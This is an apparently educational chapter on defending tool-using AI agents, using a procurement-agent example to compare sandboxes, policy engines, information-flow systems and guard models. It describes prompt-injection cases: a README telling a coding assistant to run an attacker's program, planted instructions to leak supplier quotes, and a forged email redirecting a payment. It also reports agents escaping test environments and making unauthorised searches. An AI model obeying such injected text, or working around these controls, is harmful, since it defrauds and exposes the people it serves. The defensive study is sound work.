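Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and credentials its job requires. The procurement agent needs to search catalogues, write to suppliers and place orders. It doesn't need a tool for changing a supplier's bank details, and a planted instruction can't make it use a tool it doesn't have.

Credentials matter as much as tools. If the order tool logs in with the purchasing director's account, a flaw in the tool could expose everything the director can do. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists over-broad access tokens as a typical precondition for attacks that come through cloud services and can then spread from one system to another. A token that works only for the maintenance budget limits the loss to that budget.

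Permissions can also change during a task. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source program for running agents with several permission modes. In read-only mode, the agent can search and read but can't change anything. In another mode, it can edit files within one project but needs a person's approval for broad commands or network access. The procurement firm could keep its agent in read-only mode while it compares quotes, and allow orders only after the manager has picked a supplier.

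Granting or withholding whole tools is a blunt method, because an attacker often wants the same tool the job requires. The procurement agent has to send email, which could also leak a rival's prices. Shi and colleagues tested a defence in which a model selects the tools for each task and removes the rest. This defence blocked more legitimate work and let through more attacks than rules that also covered the arguments of each call. In the bearings example, permissions don't help, because the agent is supposed to place orders for maintenance and so the order for 400 packs passes.

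### What the tools can reach

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent's tools run. The operating system or a similar layer limits the files they can open, the processes they can start and the network addresses they can contact. Sandboxing matters most when the agent writes and runs its own code. The procurement agent might write a short program to compare prices in 30 spreadsheets. The sandbox could let the program read the quotes but not alter them, give it one folder for its results, and limit its network access to the firm's order system. If a spreadsheet contains an instruction to upload the quotes elsewhere and the model obeys, the sandbox blocks the connection.

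Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator, and illustrates the danger with a coding assistant that has access to the web and a shell, a tool that runs any command it is given. The user asks the assistant to find a popular project and set it up. The project's introductory file contains an instruction for AI systems to download and run a program from an attacker's site, and the assistant does so. A sandbox could block the download, or at least keep the program away from the user's other files, but it wouldn't stop the model from proposing the command.

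The firm then depends on the sandbox working. Dehghantanha counts it among the components whose failure undermines the whole system, and cites a study of 11 agent frameworks that found 19 flaws attackers could use to run their own code. In 2026, agents also reached external systems from test environments that were supposed to contain them.

Even a perfect sandbox is often too coarse. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of forbidding all external email, which prevents leaks but also stops legitimate work, such as the procurement agent's requests for quotes. The sandbox also has to allow connections to the order system, so it wouldn't block the order for 400 packs either.

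### Checking the details of a call

A policy engine can catch the mistake because it looks at the supplier, the quantity and the price. Jin and colleagues define its job in Agentao as a function:

$$d = D(t, a, s, P), \qquad d \text{ is one of: allow, prompt, deny}$$

Here $d$ is the decision, $t$ the tool, $a$ the arguments of the call, $s$ the state of the running system (such as its permission mode) and $P$ the policy. In the bearings order, the tool creates orders, and the arguments are the supplier, the item and 400 packs. "Prompt" means asking a person, which has its own weaknesses. An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask, so the firm has to decide in advance which calls the agent may make.

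Agentao reaches its decision in a fixed order:

1. It denies actions on a built-in list of unsafe ones.
2. In read-only mode, it denies any tool that isn't marked as read-only.
3. It denies calls that match a restriction set for this run.
4. It applies the first matching rule set by the host, here the procurement firm.
5. It applies the first matching rule of the current permission mode.
6. If nothing has matched, it asks a person when the tool carries a confirmation flag, and otherwise allows the call.

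The order matters because the first match in steps 4 and 5 ends the search. Suppose the firm has one rule that allows orders from approved suppliers and another that requires approval above $2,000. If the supplier rule comes first, the $12,000 order goes through because the supplier is on the list. If the approval rule comes first, the order has to wait for approval. Restrictions for a single run come before the firm's general rules for the same reason. If the manager freezes all orders during a stocktake, a broad permission to buy from approved suppliers can't override the freeze.

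Because of the last step, Agentao may allow every call to a tool if a firm adds it and forgets to write a rule or set the flag. Jin and colleagues describe their procedure as conservative, which fits its handling of malformed calls and unknown tools but fits less well for a known tool without a rule.

The firm could write its spending rule like this, in the language of AgentSpec, another system for enforcing rules on agents:

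```
rule @check_large_order
trigger create_order
check
    order_total_above(2000)
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the model proposes an order, the function `order_total_above` looks up the price in the purchasing database and multiplies it by the quantity. The result is $12,000, so the software pauses the agent and shows the order to the manager, who notices that the order is for packs and rejects it. The model then proposes 40 packs for $1,200. This order passes every check. The tool sends it to the supplier, and the software adds the confirmation to the agent's context.

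The function must not take the total from the model, because a model that misinterprets the order may also output the wrong total. One of Jin and colleagues' examples has this weakness. It lets a customer-support agent send a reply without review if the call includes a confidence value of at least 0.9, but the model supplies that value. An attacker who can make the model write a harmful reply could probably also make it output a confidence value of 0.95.

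### Progent and AgentSpec compared

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured Agentao's effects. There are measurements for Progent, the system built by Shi and colleagues, and for AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested on agents that write code, control robots and drive cars.

| | Progent | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a rule | Allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions | When a certain event occurs and all checks are true, intervene |
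| Conditions | Comparisons, lists and text patterns | Any function a programmer can write |
| If no rule matches | The call is blocked | The call proceeds |
| Effect on safety | Attack success rate on AgentDojo: 39.9% without Progent, 1.0% with it. On ASB: 70.3% without, 3.9% with | A robot agent's hazardous tasks fell to 0% in all ten categories, from as much as 78.57% |
| Effect on ordinary tasks | Little change | The robot agent's success fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
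| Delay | Not reported | About 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate the checks |

Progent always applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, so listing them in the wrong order can't create a loophole. It also blocks any call that matches no rule, which protects a firm that forgets to write one. AgentSpec allows more complicated conditions. It can calculate the cost of the bearings from a database, whereas Progent's conditions contain no arithmetic and refer only to the call's arguments.

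The simpler conditions let Progent do something useful in return. A program called an SMT solver, which checks whether logical formulas can be true, can compare two policies and determine whether one permits anything the other doesn't. Progent relies on this because it has a language model write a new policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent accepts a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

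$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The new policy may remove permissions without approval, but not add them. For example, once the manager has chosen a supplier, Progent can automatically limit orders to that supplier. If a planted instruction causes the model to add a stranger's email address to the policy, the solver detects the addition and Progent requests approval. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates needed approval on AgentDojo.

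Their main results don't test this guarantee. The experiments simulated a careless user by approving every addition automatically, so the solver couldn't block anything. The fall from 39.9% to 1.0% therefore shows that GPT-4o wrote good policies, which the software then enforced. The first policy alone, which the model wrote before reading any outside text, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate was 0%.

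Progent also helped models that already resisted attacks well. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. Three kinds of adaptive attack, including one that told the model to allow all tools when it updated the policy, raised the rate only slightly.

The AgentSpec results need a different caution, because people wrote the rules for the kinds of danger that appeared in the tests. Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe programs in a test of 750 risky programming instructions across 25 categories. Of the 333 programs the rules flagged, the researchers judged 58 harmless on inspection. At a firm with a similar rate, about one in six interruptions would have someone reviewing a harmless action.

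For rules that only stop an action, the delay is negligible compared with the 25.4 seconds the coding agent took on average to finish a task. A rule that sends the action to a person or another model for review delays it for as long as the review takes. Progent must also add some delay, because it uses extra model calls to write and update its policies.

### When blocking an action helps finish the task

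Safety checks made agents more useful in Reddy and colleagues' airline tests, though they made the robot slightly less useful. If an agent cancels a booking that it wasn't allowed to cancel, the database is wrong and the task has failed, whatever the agent does next. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent a chance to find the right solution.

The researchers placed four checks, which they call gates, between the agent and its tools. Each is a short piece of code that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates use no language model and can't change the data. The researchers ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each of 50 tasks, with and without the gates.

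The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Another 15 runs per task gave nearly the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five of the original runs, compared with 8% without gates. Of the 31 additional successes in those runs, 25 came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change on the other tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

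The gates varied widely in quality. The researchers compared rejected calls from several sets of runs with the correct solutions to see whether each rejection was justified.

| What the gate checked | Calls rejected | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the airline's policy allows the cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Whether the agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Whether a baggage change follows the allowance | 42 | 2 |
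| Whether the number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

Deterministic code can be consistently wrong. The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time, and the cancellation gate accounted for almost all the benefit.

The cancellation gate was especially useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while those without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate looks up the facts in the database, so it doesn't matter how convincing the customer is. The procurement firm could likewise check a supplier's new bank details against its own records instead of the supplier's email.

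Newer models may benefit too. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers haven't repeated the experiment, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Similar gates didn't help in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced most of the rules. Success fell there from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance. A firm that controls its own order tool should therefore consider putting the spending limit in the tool itself.

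Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, and they didn't check whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. Some of the gain may come from the explanation the agent receives after a rejection rather than from the block itself.

Designers have to decide what that explanation should tell the agent. Progent's default message contains the reason and a request to try other tools or arguments, while Agentao's contains an instruction not to attempt the same action by other means. Progent's message helps an agent recover from an honest mistake, but it could also encourage an agent bent on finishing the task to look for a way around the rule. Neither message guarantees recovery. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times.

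The firm also has to decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that faulty code wouldn't block legitimate work. That was reasonable for a simulated airline, but the firm should block a payment until someone repairs the check.

### What rules on single calls miss

A rule covers only what its author thought of. If the firm had limited orders to a quantity of 400 instead of a price of $2,000, the order for 400 packs would have passed, because the number in the quantity field was 400. Some decisions are also hard to reduce to a rule. Software can check whether a price exceeds a limit, but it can't easily tell whether a supplier's excuse for a late delivery is reasonable.

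Some attacks require no forbidden action. A supplier could fill its website with false claims that persuade the agent to choose its bearings over better ones. The order would still go to an approved supplier, for the right quantity and within budget. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't stop this kind of manipulation, and they left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests. Progent also can't stop the agent from giving its user false information, since a written answer isn't a tool call.

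A general shell tool makes detailed rules much less effective. Software can check the supplier and quantity in a call to a `create_order` tool because they are in separate fields, but a shell command is a single piece of text, and the same action can be written in many ways. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by looking for a particular delete command in the agent's code, but a program can delete files with other commands or build the command from fragments while it runs. The firm would do better to remove the shell and provide separate tools for the few things the agent needs to do. If the agent must have a shell, the sandbox has to provide most of the protection.

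Rules also work only on calls that pass through the policy engine. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its outside tools, which lets a firm use it without changing the agent's code. But a tool built into the agent may bypass the proxy. Rules are harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen, because a click has coordinates but no named supplier or price. Progent doesn't yet support such agents.

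Two permitted calls can also be harmful together. The procurement agent is allowed to read one supplier's quote and to email another supplier, but if it does both, it can leak the first supplier's price. It could also get around the $2,000 limit by splitting a large order into several small ones. Palumbo and colleagues argue that many policies for agents have to consider which earlier messages and documents influenced an action, and this requires rules that track data from one step to the next.

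### Who writes the rules

Several people have a legitimate say in what the procurement agent may do. The firm's lawyers may forbid purchases from certain countries, the agent's developer may restrict a risky tool, and the maintenance manager may set a limit for one order. Progent puts their policies in layers ranked by priority. Lower layers can't allow a call that the top layer forbids. A lower-layer policy for a particular task also can't narrow what the top layer explicitly allows, so the firm should use the top layer mainly for prohibitions.

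Writing the rules by hand is slow. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also calls it error-prone, and points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies. The baggage gate in the airline tests supports this criticism, since the people who wrote it had the airline's policy in front of them and still got the rule wrong.

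Language models can help write policies. Shi and colleagues tried several models as policy writers, and each model's policies reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to below 5%. On ASB, most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the success rate on ASB to 0%.

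Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from descriptions of the risks and a few examples. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code on programming tasks o1 hadn't seen. For the robot agent, they report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, so nearly all the actions the rules stopped were dangerous, but about three in ten dangerous actions got through. The driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

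Some of o1's rules for protecting important system files were too narrow, covering only the files named in the examples. When the instruction was vague, a rule could be far too strict. Given a guideline against pouring liquids in unsafe ways, o1 banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. A model told to "be careful with new suppliers" might similarly block every order from a supplier the firm hasn't used before.

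These results suggest letting a model draft the rules and having someone who knows the business correct them. That person needs to read the rules and see what they do. The procurement firm could run the draft rules on last year's purchase orders and count how many good orders they would have stopped. It should also add bad orders, such as one for ten times the usual quantity and one with altered bank details, to check that the rules catch them. Reddy and colleagues recommend auditing gates separately for each policy and each model, because gates that suit one model may block too much of another's work.

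## Rules that depend on earlier steps and on where data came from

Suppose the procurement agent reads a quote from one supplier, Harlow, and then emails another, Brandt. Rules that check each call separately allow both steps, even if the email reveals Harlow's price. The firm needs a rule that blocks an email to Brandt only when it uses information from Harlow's quote. To apply that rule, software must keep a record of earlier steps and of where data came from.

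### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0, 1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent's identity, with whatever the organisation has registered about it, $P_i$ is the path of steps completed so far, and $s^*$ is the proposed next action. The organisation's state, $\Sigma$, holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which other agents have read which data. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy $j$. A policy against leaking prices could return 1 for an email to Brandt if the path includes Harlow's quote, and 0 for the same email if it does not.

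Static access control is a special case of this function that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action proposed. It returns 0 if the agent has permission for that type of action and 1 if it doesn't. Since it doesn't use the path, it returns the same value for both emails. A spending limit also uses the call's arguments, but not the path.

Software doesn't have to reread the whole path at every step. For most policies it can keep a short summary, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has approved the task, and the number of steps so far. One of the example policies applies when the agent is about to send something outside the organisation. It divides the highest sensitivity so far by the top of the scale. If Harlow's quote rates 3 out of 5, every later external email scores 0.6. The policy engine then combines the scores from all policies:

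$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Scores of 0.6 and 0.1 combine to 0.64, which the engine compares with the organisation's thresholds to allow, pause or block the action. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 also combine to 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of policies could block actions that no single policy would. The formula also treats violations as independent, so a quote that triggers two policies is counted twice.

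The paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments. Its authors include people from Kyvvu, which is developing this kind of policy engine. Nobody has yet compared the scores with how often violations occur, so Kyvvu's engine treats them as signs of severity, and a score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of a leak. The main argument doesn't depend on the scores, because a rule about a sequence needs the sequence as an input and most of the policies the paper describes give a yes or no.

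The order of steps still doesn't show whether the email to Brandt contains anything from the quote. The agent may have read the quote and then asked Brandt only about delivery days.

### Keeping outside text away from the plan

Information-flow control is an established technique for tracking where data came from and where it goes. Software labels each piece of data with its origin or sensitivity, keeps the labels when it copies or combines data, and checks them before the data leaves the system. This is difficult with language models because anything in the context can influence anything the model writes.

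CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, deals with this by keeping untrusted text out of the context of the model that plans the task. Suppose the maintenance manager asks the agent to pay Harlow's invoice for the bearings:

1. A planning model receives the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the order, finds the invoice email, extracts the amount and pays the account listed on the order.
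2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the supplier's email in a variable, and the planning model never sees the text.
3. To extract the amount from the email, the interpreter calls a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value in a specified format.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
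5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy. The payment tool, for example, might accept an account number only from the firm's own records.

If the email contains an instruction to forward all competing quotes, the second model may return nonsense instead of an amount. But it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before either model read the email. A dishonest supplier can still state the wrong amount, so the payment policy should also check the amount against the order.

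The agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under CaMeL's guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The seven-point loss is modest for a defence that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. But CaMeL guarantees only that the agent won't do what the policies forbid, and the supplier's text may still be false.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActGov* that a plan fixed in advance can be too restrictive when the agent discovers the right target only while working. Their system and the three described next let the model choose each step as it goes, then check that step before it takes effect.

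### Four records of history and origin

#### FORGE

In FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues record an agent's messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. People write the rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. The rule against leaking prices could look like this:

```
Carries(e, s) :- QuoteFrom(e, s).
Carries(e, s) :- DependsOn(e, d), Carries(d, s).
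Deny(a) :- EmailTo(a, r), Carries(a, s), r != s.
```

The first line marks an event that is a quote from supplier `s`. The second passes the mark to any event that depends on a marked one. Because the second line refers to itself, it passes the mark on through any number of summaries and drafts. The third line blocks an email to `r` if it carries a quote from anyone other than `r`.

FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on every message in its context, since nobody can tell which ones the model used. This can block a harmless email by recording a dependency that doesn't exist, but leaving out a real dependency can hide a leak.

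In a small test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarise a document containing a planted instruction to send secret files to an outsider. When its only safeguard was a prompt against leaking data, it sent the files in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, and it still sent a harmless summary in all five trials of a separate task.

#### Tether

FORGE depends on knowing what each tool call does, which is difficult when the agent can run any program. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) determines this by first running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the files the command reads and writes, and holds back the command's network requests. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether saves the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

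Tether keeps a label for each file and one for the agent's context. Leaving out some details about folders, reading a file and copying one change the labels as follows:

$$\text{read } r: \ \mathcal{T}' = \mathcal{T} \sqcup \sigma(r) \qquad\qquad \text{copy } s \text{ to } d: \ \sigma'(d) = \sigma(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the label on the agent's context, $\sigma(r)$ is the label on file $r$, and $\sqcup$ picks the stricter of two labels. Suppose the procurement agent uploads a harmless file, `report.txt`, to an outside site. It then copies Harlow's quote over that file and repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the file now has the quote's label. Copying doesn't put the quote into the model's context, so the agent can still upload other public files.

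Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, stopped 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs.

These results cover only runs whose actions Tether could trace, which excludes work in background processes and databases. In each benchmark, more than a fifth of the runs required someone to judge the content itself, such as whether a permitted change to a program was malicious, and no rule on data flows can do that. The researchers also used runs from the benchmarks to refine their policy, so a firm's policy for its own agent will probably score lower at first.

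#### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tracks individual values. A policy author marks certain arguments as protected, such as the recipient of a payment, and labels each data source as trusted or untrusted. When the agent proposes a payment, AgentCap checks where the recipient has appeared during the session and refuses the call if it was only in untrusted text. If a trusted source, such as the manager, also mentioned the recipient, the call can go ahead.

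An approved call receives a token, a signed permission that might be valid for one use within 30 seconds. AgentCap represents history simply, by requiring the agent to hold one token before it gets another or by forbidding certain combinations. For example, the firm could prevent the agent from holding both permission to read confidential quotes and permission to email outsiders in the same session.

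The agent's model also has to label each call with a purpose, which AgentCap compares with a list of permitted purposes. This offers little protection against a planted instruction, because a model following one can label a payment to an attacker "pay bill", so the check on the recipient has to stop the payment.

Each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score, which starts at 0.8, by 30%. With the default settings, the agent loses permission to change anything after two refusals, and AgentCap suspends it after three. This would stop an attacker who probes for gaps, but it would also stop an honest agent that keeps retrying a rejected call, as one did in the simulated airline.

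#### ActGov

ActGov converts each proposed call and its context into a fixed set of facts, such as whether the task permits the tool and where an argument came from. Ordinary code fills in the facts it can read directly, and a language model fills in those that require understanding text. Fixed rules then determine how the call is handled.

A language model also drafts the rules before deployment. A solver then searches all possible combinations of facts for one that the rules allow but that violates a stated safety requirement. If the solver finds one, the model revises the rules, and administrators confirm the final version.

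The search can show that the rules have no such gap, but not that the facts are correct. If a supplier's email contains a forged message from the manager, the model might record the manager as the source of a bank account, and correct rules would then produce a wrong decision. Limiting the model to narrow questions with fixed answers should reduce such mistakes, but this design depends on a model's judgement at a point where the other three designs don't need it.

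| | What the software records | What it checks before an action | Where a model's judgement remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | A graph of messages, calls and results | Everything that may have influenced the action | Translating written policies into rules, if the firm chooses this |
| Tether | Labels on files and on the agent's context | The effects of a trial run | Drafting the policy |
| AgentCap | The sources of values seen in the session | The origin of protected arguments, and the permissions the agent holds | Stating the purpose of each call |
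| ActGov | A fixed set of facts about the call and its context | Whether the facts satisfy the rules | Filling in some of the facts, including an argument's origin |

### A supplier's new bank account

Suppose an attacker has broken into Harlow's mailbox. The manager asks the agent to pay Harlow $1,200 for the 40 packs of bearings, and the task unfolds like this:

1. The agent reads the purchase order in the firm's database, which lists an account ending in 4471.
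2. It reads an email from Harlow's address. The email gives a new account ending in 9026 and asks the firm to update the order before paying.
3. The model proposes a call that changes the account on the order to 9026.
4. The model proposes a payment of $1,200 to the account on the order.

A rule that checks each call separately could compare the payment with the purchase order, but by the fourth step the two match because the order, stored in a database the firm trusts, now contains the attacker's account. The firm therefore has to stop the third step.

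With AgentCap, the policy author would mark the account number in the update call as a protected argument. The software finds 9026 in the untrusted email but not in the manager's request or the original order, so it refuses the change and tells the agent why. The agent can then report the reason to the manager.

Whoever writes this policy could easily protect the recipient of the payment but forget the update. The change would then go through, and the payment check would find 9026 in a trusted record. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe similar gaps behind some of the attacks that still succeeded in their tests. Some of these attacks used arguments that the policy didn't protect, and others used values from fields that nobody had labelled.

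A FORGE rule could block any change of bank details that depends on a supplier's email. If the rule checked only where the call as a whole came from, it would also block the change when a manager has typed in the new account number, because the email is still in the model's context. The rule should therefore check where the account number itself came from.

CaMeL's plan probably wouldn't include the third step, because the manager asked only for a payment and the planning model wouldn't have seen the email. ActGov's rules could refuse the change or require a confirmation if its model correctly identified the email as the source. Tether would be a poor fit because it doesn't yet trace what happens inside a database, so it could only block the connection altogether.

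Suppliers sometimes change banks, and none of these systems can verify whether the email is true. Someone at the firm has to call Harlow on a number already on file, then enter the new account or record the confirmation somewhere the agent can't write.

### When labels spread too far

The Datalog rule against leaking prices has a serious drawback for an agent meant to compare quotes, because it stops the agent from emailing the suppliers it has compared. Once the agent has read quotes from both Harlow and Brandt, everything it writes depends on both. The rule then blocks any email to Harlow because it depends on Brandt's quote, and blocks emails to Brandt for the same reason.

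The firm could run a separate session for each supplier, with only that supplier's messages in the context, and do the comparison in another session that has no email tool. It could also use a rule that checks the arguments of a call instead of everything in the context.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. The first, from a system called FIDES, blocks consequential calls whenever the context contains untrusted text. The second checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The table also includes a simpler defence, in which a model chooses which tools to permit based on the user's request. In every row, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

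| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool selection | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FIDES policy on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Policy on actions and arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The policy on actions and arguments was almost as secure as the FIDES policy, and the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under it. The agent still completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than with no added defence. Compared with tool selection, the policy prevented about two more successful attacks in every hundred attempts but lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 11 percentage points. That trade-off could be worthwhile for payments but is hard to justify for an agent that only drafts emails.

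AgentCap reduced ordinary task completion less than FORGE did. With GPT-5.4, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 33.23% to 0.00%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09%, and task completion fell by 3.1 points. Each test was run only once, with fixed attacks that did not search for unprotected arguments. Undefended GPT-4o was also far more vulnerable here than in the FORGE experiment, so the tests probably differed too much for a fair comparison of the two systems.

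Labels can also spread through ordinary software behaviour. In the Tether experiments, some harmless agents searched the whole disk for a word. The search opened every file, including secret ones, so Tether treated the agent as having read them and blocked its later actions. These searches caused 17 of the 74 false alarms.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that catches every attack and wrongly blocks 4.7% of harmless runs will raise about 48 alarms per 1,000 runs, about 47 of them false.

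Rules that use history don't always lower task success. Palumbo and colleagues also turned the airline and shop policies from τ²-bench into Datalog rules. One rule prevents the agent from adding baggage to a booking unless the customer asked for it. Averaged over three models, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. Like the airline gates, these rules mostly stop mistakes, whereas rules about untrusted text also block correct actions.

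### Several agents and long-term memory

The record has to cover every agent that handles the data. Suppose the firm has one agent to negotiate with Harlow and another to negotiate with Brandt. If the first asks the second for advice and includes Harlow's price in the question, the second agent's own path doesn't include the step where Harlow gave the quote. To trace the price, the policy needs the shared state $\Sigma$ or a graph that links the two agents.

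Palumbo and colleagues tested this kind of rule in a multi-agent system that looks up drug information. An agent was supposed to get a supervisor's approval before searching a government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised searches in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none, because it enforced a rule requiring an approval from the same agent's current session. The agents reached the correct answer in all 15 runs either way, but the average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 seconds without it.

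AgentCap also controls the permissions that one agent passes to another. A supervising agent can give a worker permission for the same action on the same resource, but the worker's permission can't last longer or allow more uses than the supervisor's own. An agent that receives only a message gets no permissions. These rules limit what the worker can do, but they don't record which secrets the message contained.

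Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much history an agent should inherit from another agent it has delegated a task to. Labels would spread through the whole organisation if it inherited all of them, but data could leak by passing through one more agent if it inherited none. Kyvvu's engine may also miss a violation when many agents act at once, because it doesn't update the shared state for all of them at the same instant.

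Long-term memory creates a similar gap between tasks. Suppose the agent reads the false email on Monday and saves a note that Harlow's account now ends in 9026. On Friday, the agent starts a new session with a clean context and looks up the account in its notes. Friday's path contains no supplier email, so a policy that checks only that path won't detect a problem.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found more research on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or repairing it. They argue that each stored item needs a record of its source, who may use it, and whether it counts as evidence or can authorise an action. Harlow's new account number might be useful evidence that someone should call the supplier, but it shouldn't authorise a payment.

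Memory systems often condense old material to save space, which can remove the source. "Harlow emailed to say its account is now 9026" might become "Harlow's account: 9026". The software therefore has to store the origin separately from the text and carry it into every summary. With these records, the firm could also trace a false note to the orders and later notes that relied on it, which would remain if the firm deleted only the original. A developer can similarly use provenance to find what a compromised website contributed to a training set.

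The systems described here have made limited progress on this. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking data through persistent memory to future work. Palumbo and colleagues describe a deployment on OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose users share its memory, in which FORGE stopped private information from passing between users. In Tether, a file the agent creates takes on the label of the agent's context. A notes file would therefore start with the right label, but the monitor would have to preserve that label between sessions.

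### When the next step depends on untrusted text

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions from outside. The manager might ask it to return a faulty batch of bearings using Harlow's returns procedure. Harlow's email gives a return address, a form and a deadline. CaMeL's planning model can't write these steps in advance because they aren't in its input. AgentCap would reject the return address if the author had marked it as protected, because it appears only in the supplier's email.

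The firm could let the planning model read the email, but this would give the supplier influence over every tool the agent has. It could instead start a separate task for the return, in which the agent can fill in the form and book a courier but can't read other quotes or make payments. This would limit the harm the supplier's instructions could cause.

Information-flow systems also have operations for deliberately changing a label. Endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted, and declassification permits wider sharing of confidential data. For example, the firm could endorse a return address after software matches it to one of Harlow's registered warehouses. Sistla and colleagues left both operations out of Tether because their benchmark policy didn't need them, but they say adding them would be easy.

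A procurement agent would need such exceptions every day, and an attacker could try to exploit each one. If the agent's model can endorse data itself, an attacker can plant an instruction telling it to do so. The decision has to rest on a source the supplier can't write to, such as the firm's own records, or on a check by a person.

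## Guard models and human approval

Suppose the procurement agent has read Brandt's quote and drafts an email telling Harlow "you will need to come down by about a tenth". A filter for figures would miss this, and a rule on data flows that caught it might also stop harmless emails. The firm therefore needs a judgement on whether the sentence gives away Brandt's price. It can get this from a guard model, which is a separate trained model that assesses inputs, outputs or proposed actions, or from a person such as the maintenance manager.

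Guard models and human reviewers can both raise false alarms by stopping harmless actions, and both can miss dangerous ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions they stop, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions they let through. A stricter reviewer usually has a lower miss rate but a higher false-alarm rate.

Small false-alarm rates add up when an agent works fast. Suppose the firm's agents make 5,000 tool calls a day, 50 for each of 100 tasks, and nearly all are harmless. A guard with a false-alarm rate of 1% wrongly stops about 50 calls a day. If its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a given task at least once is

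$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 39\%$$

If each alarm ended the task, the guard would ruin about 39 of the day's 100 tasks. If the manager instead settled each alarm in two minutes, the work would take an hour and 40 minutes a day.

### Classifiers for inputs and outputs

An input classifier checks a user's request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user receives it. Developers use them mainly against misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon.

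*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs. The oldest has separate classifiers for input and output. The next has a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together. The third runs two classifiers in sequence. The fourth, built for production, replaces the first of these two with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. This takes very little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. The second stage of the fourth design combines the probe with a separate classifier.

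If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange and sends a fraction $f$ of exchanges to a second stage costing $c_2$, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

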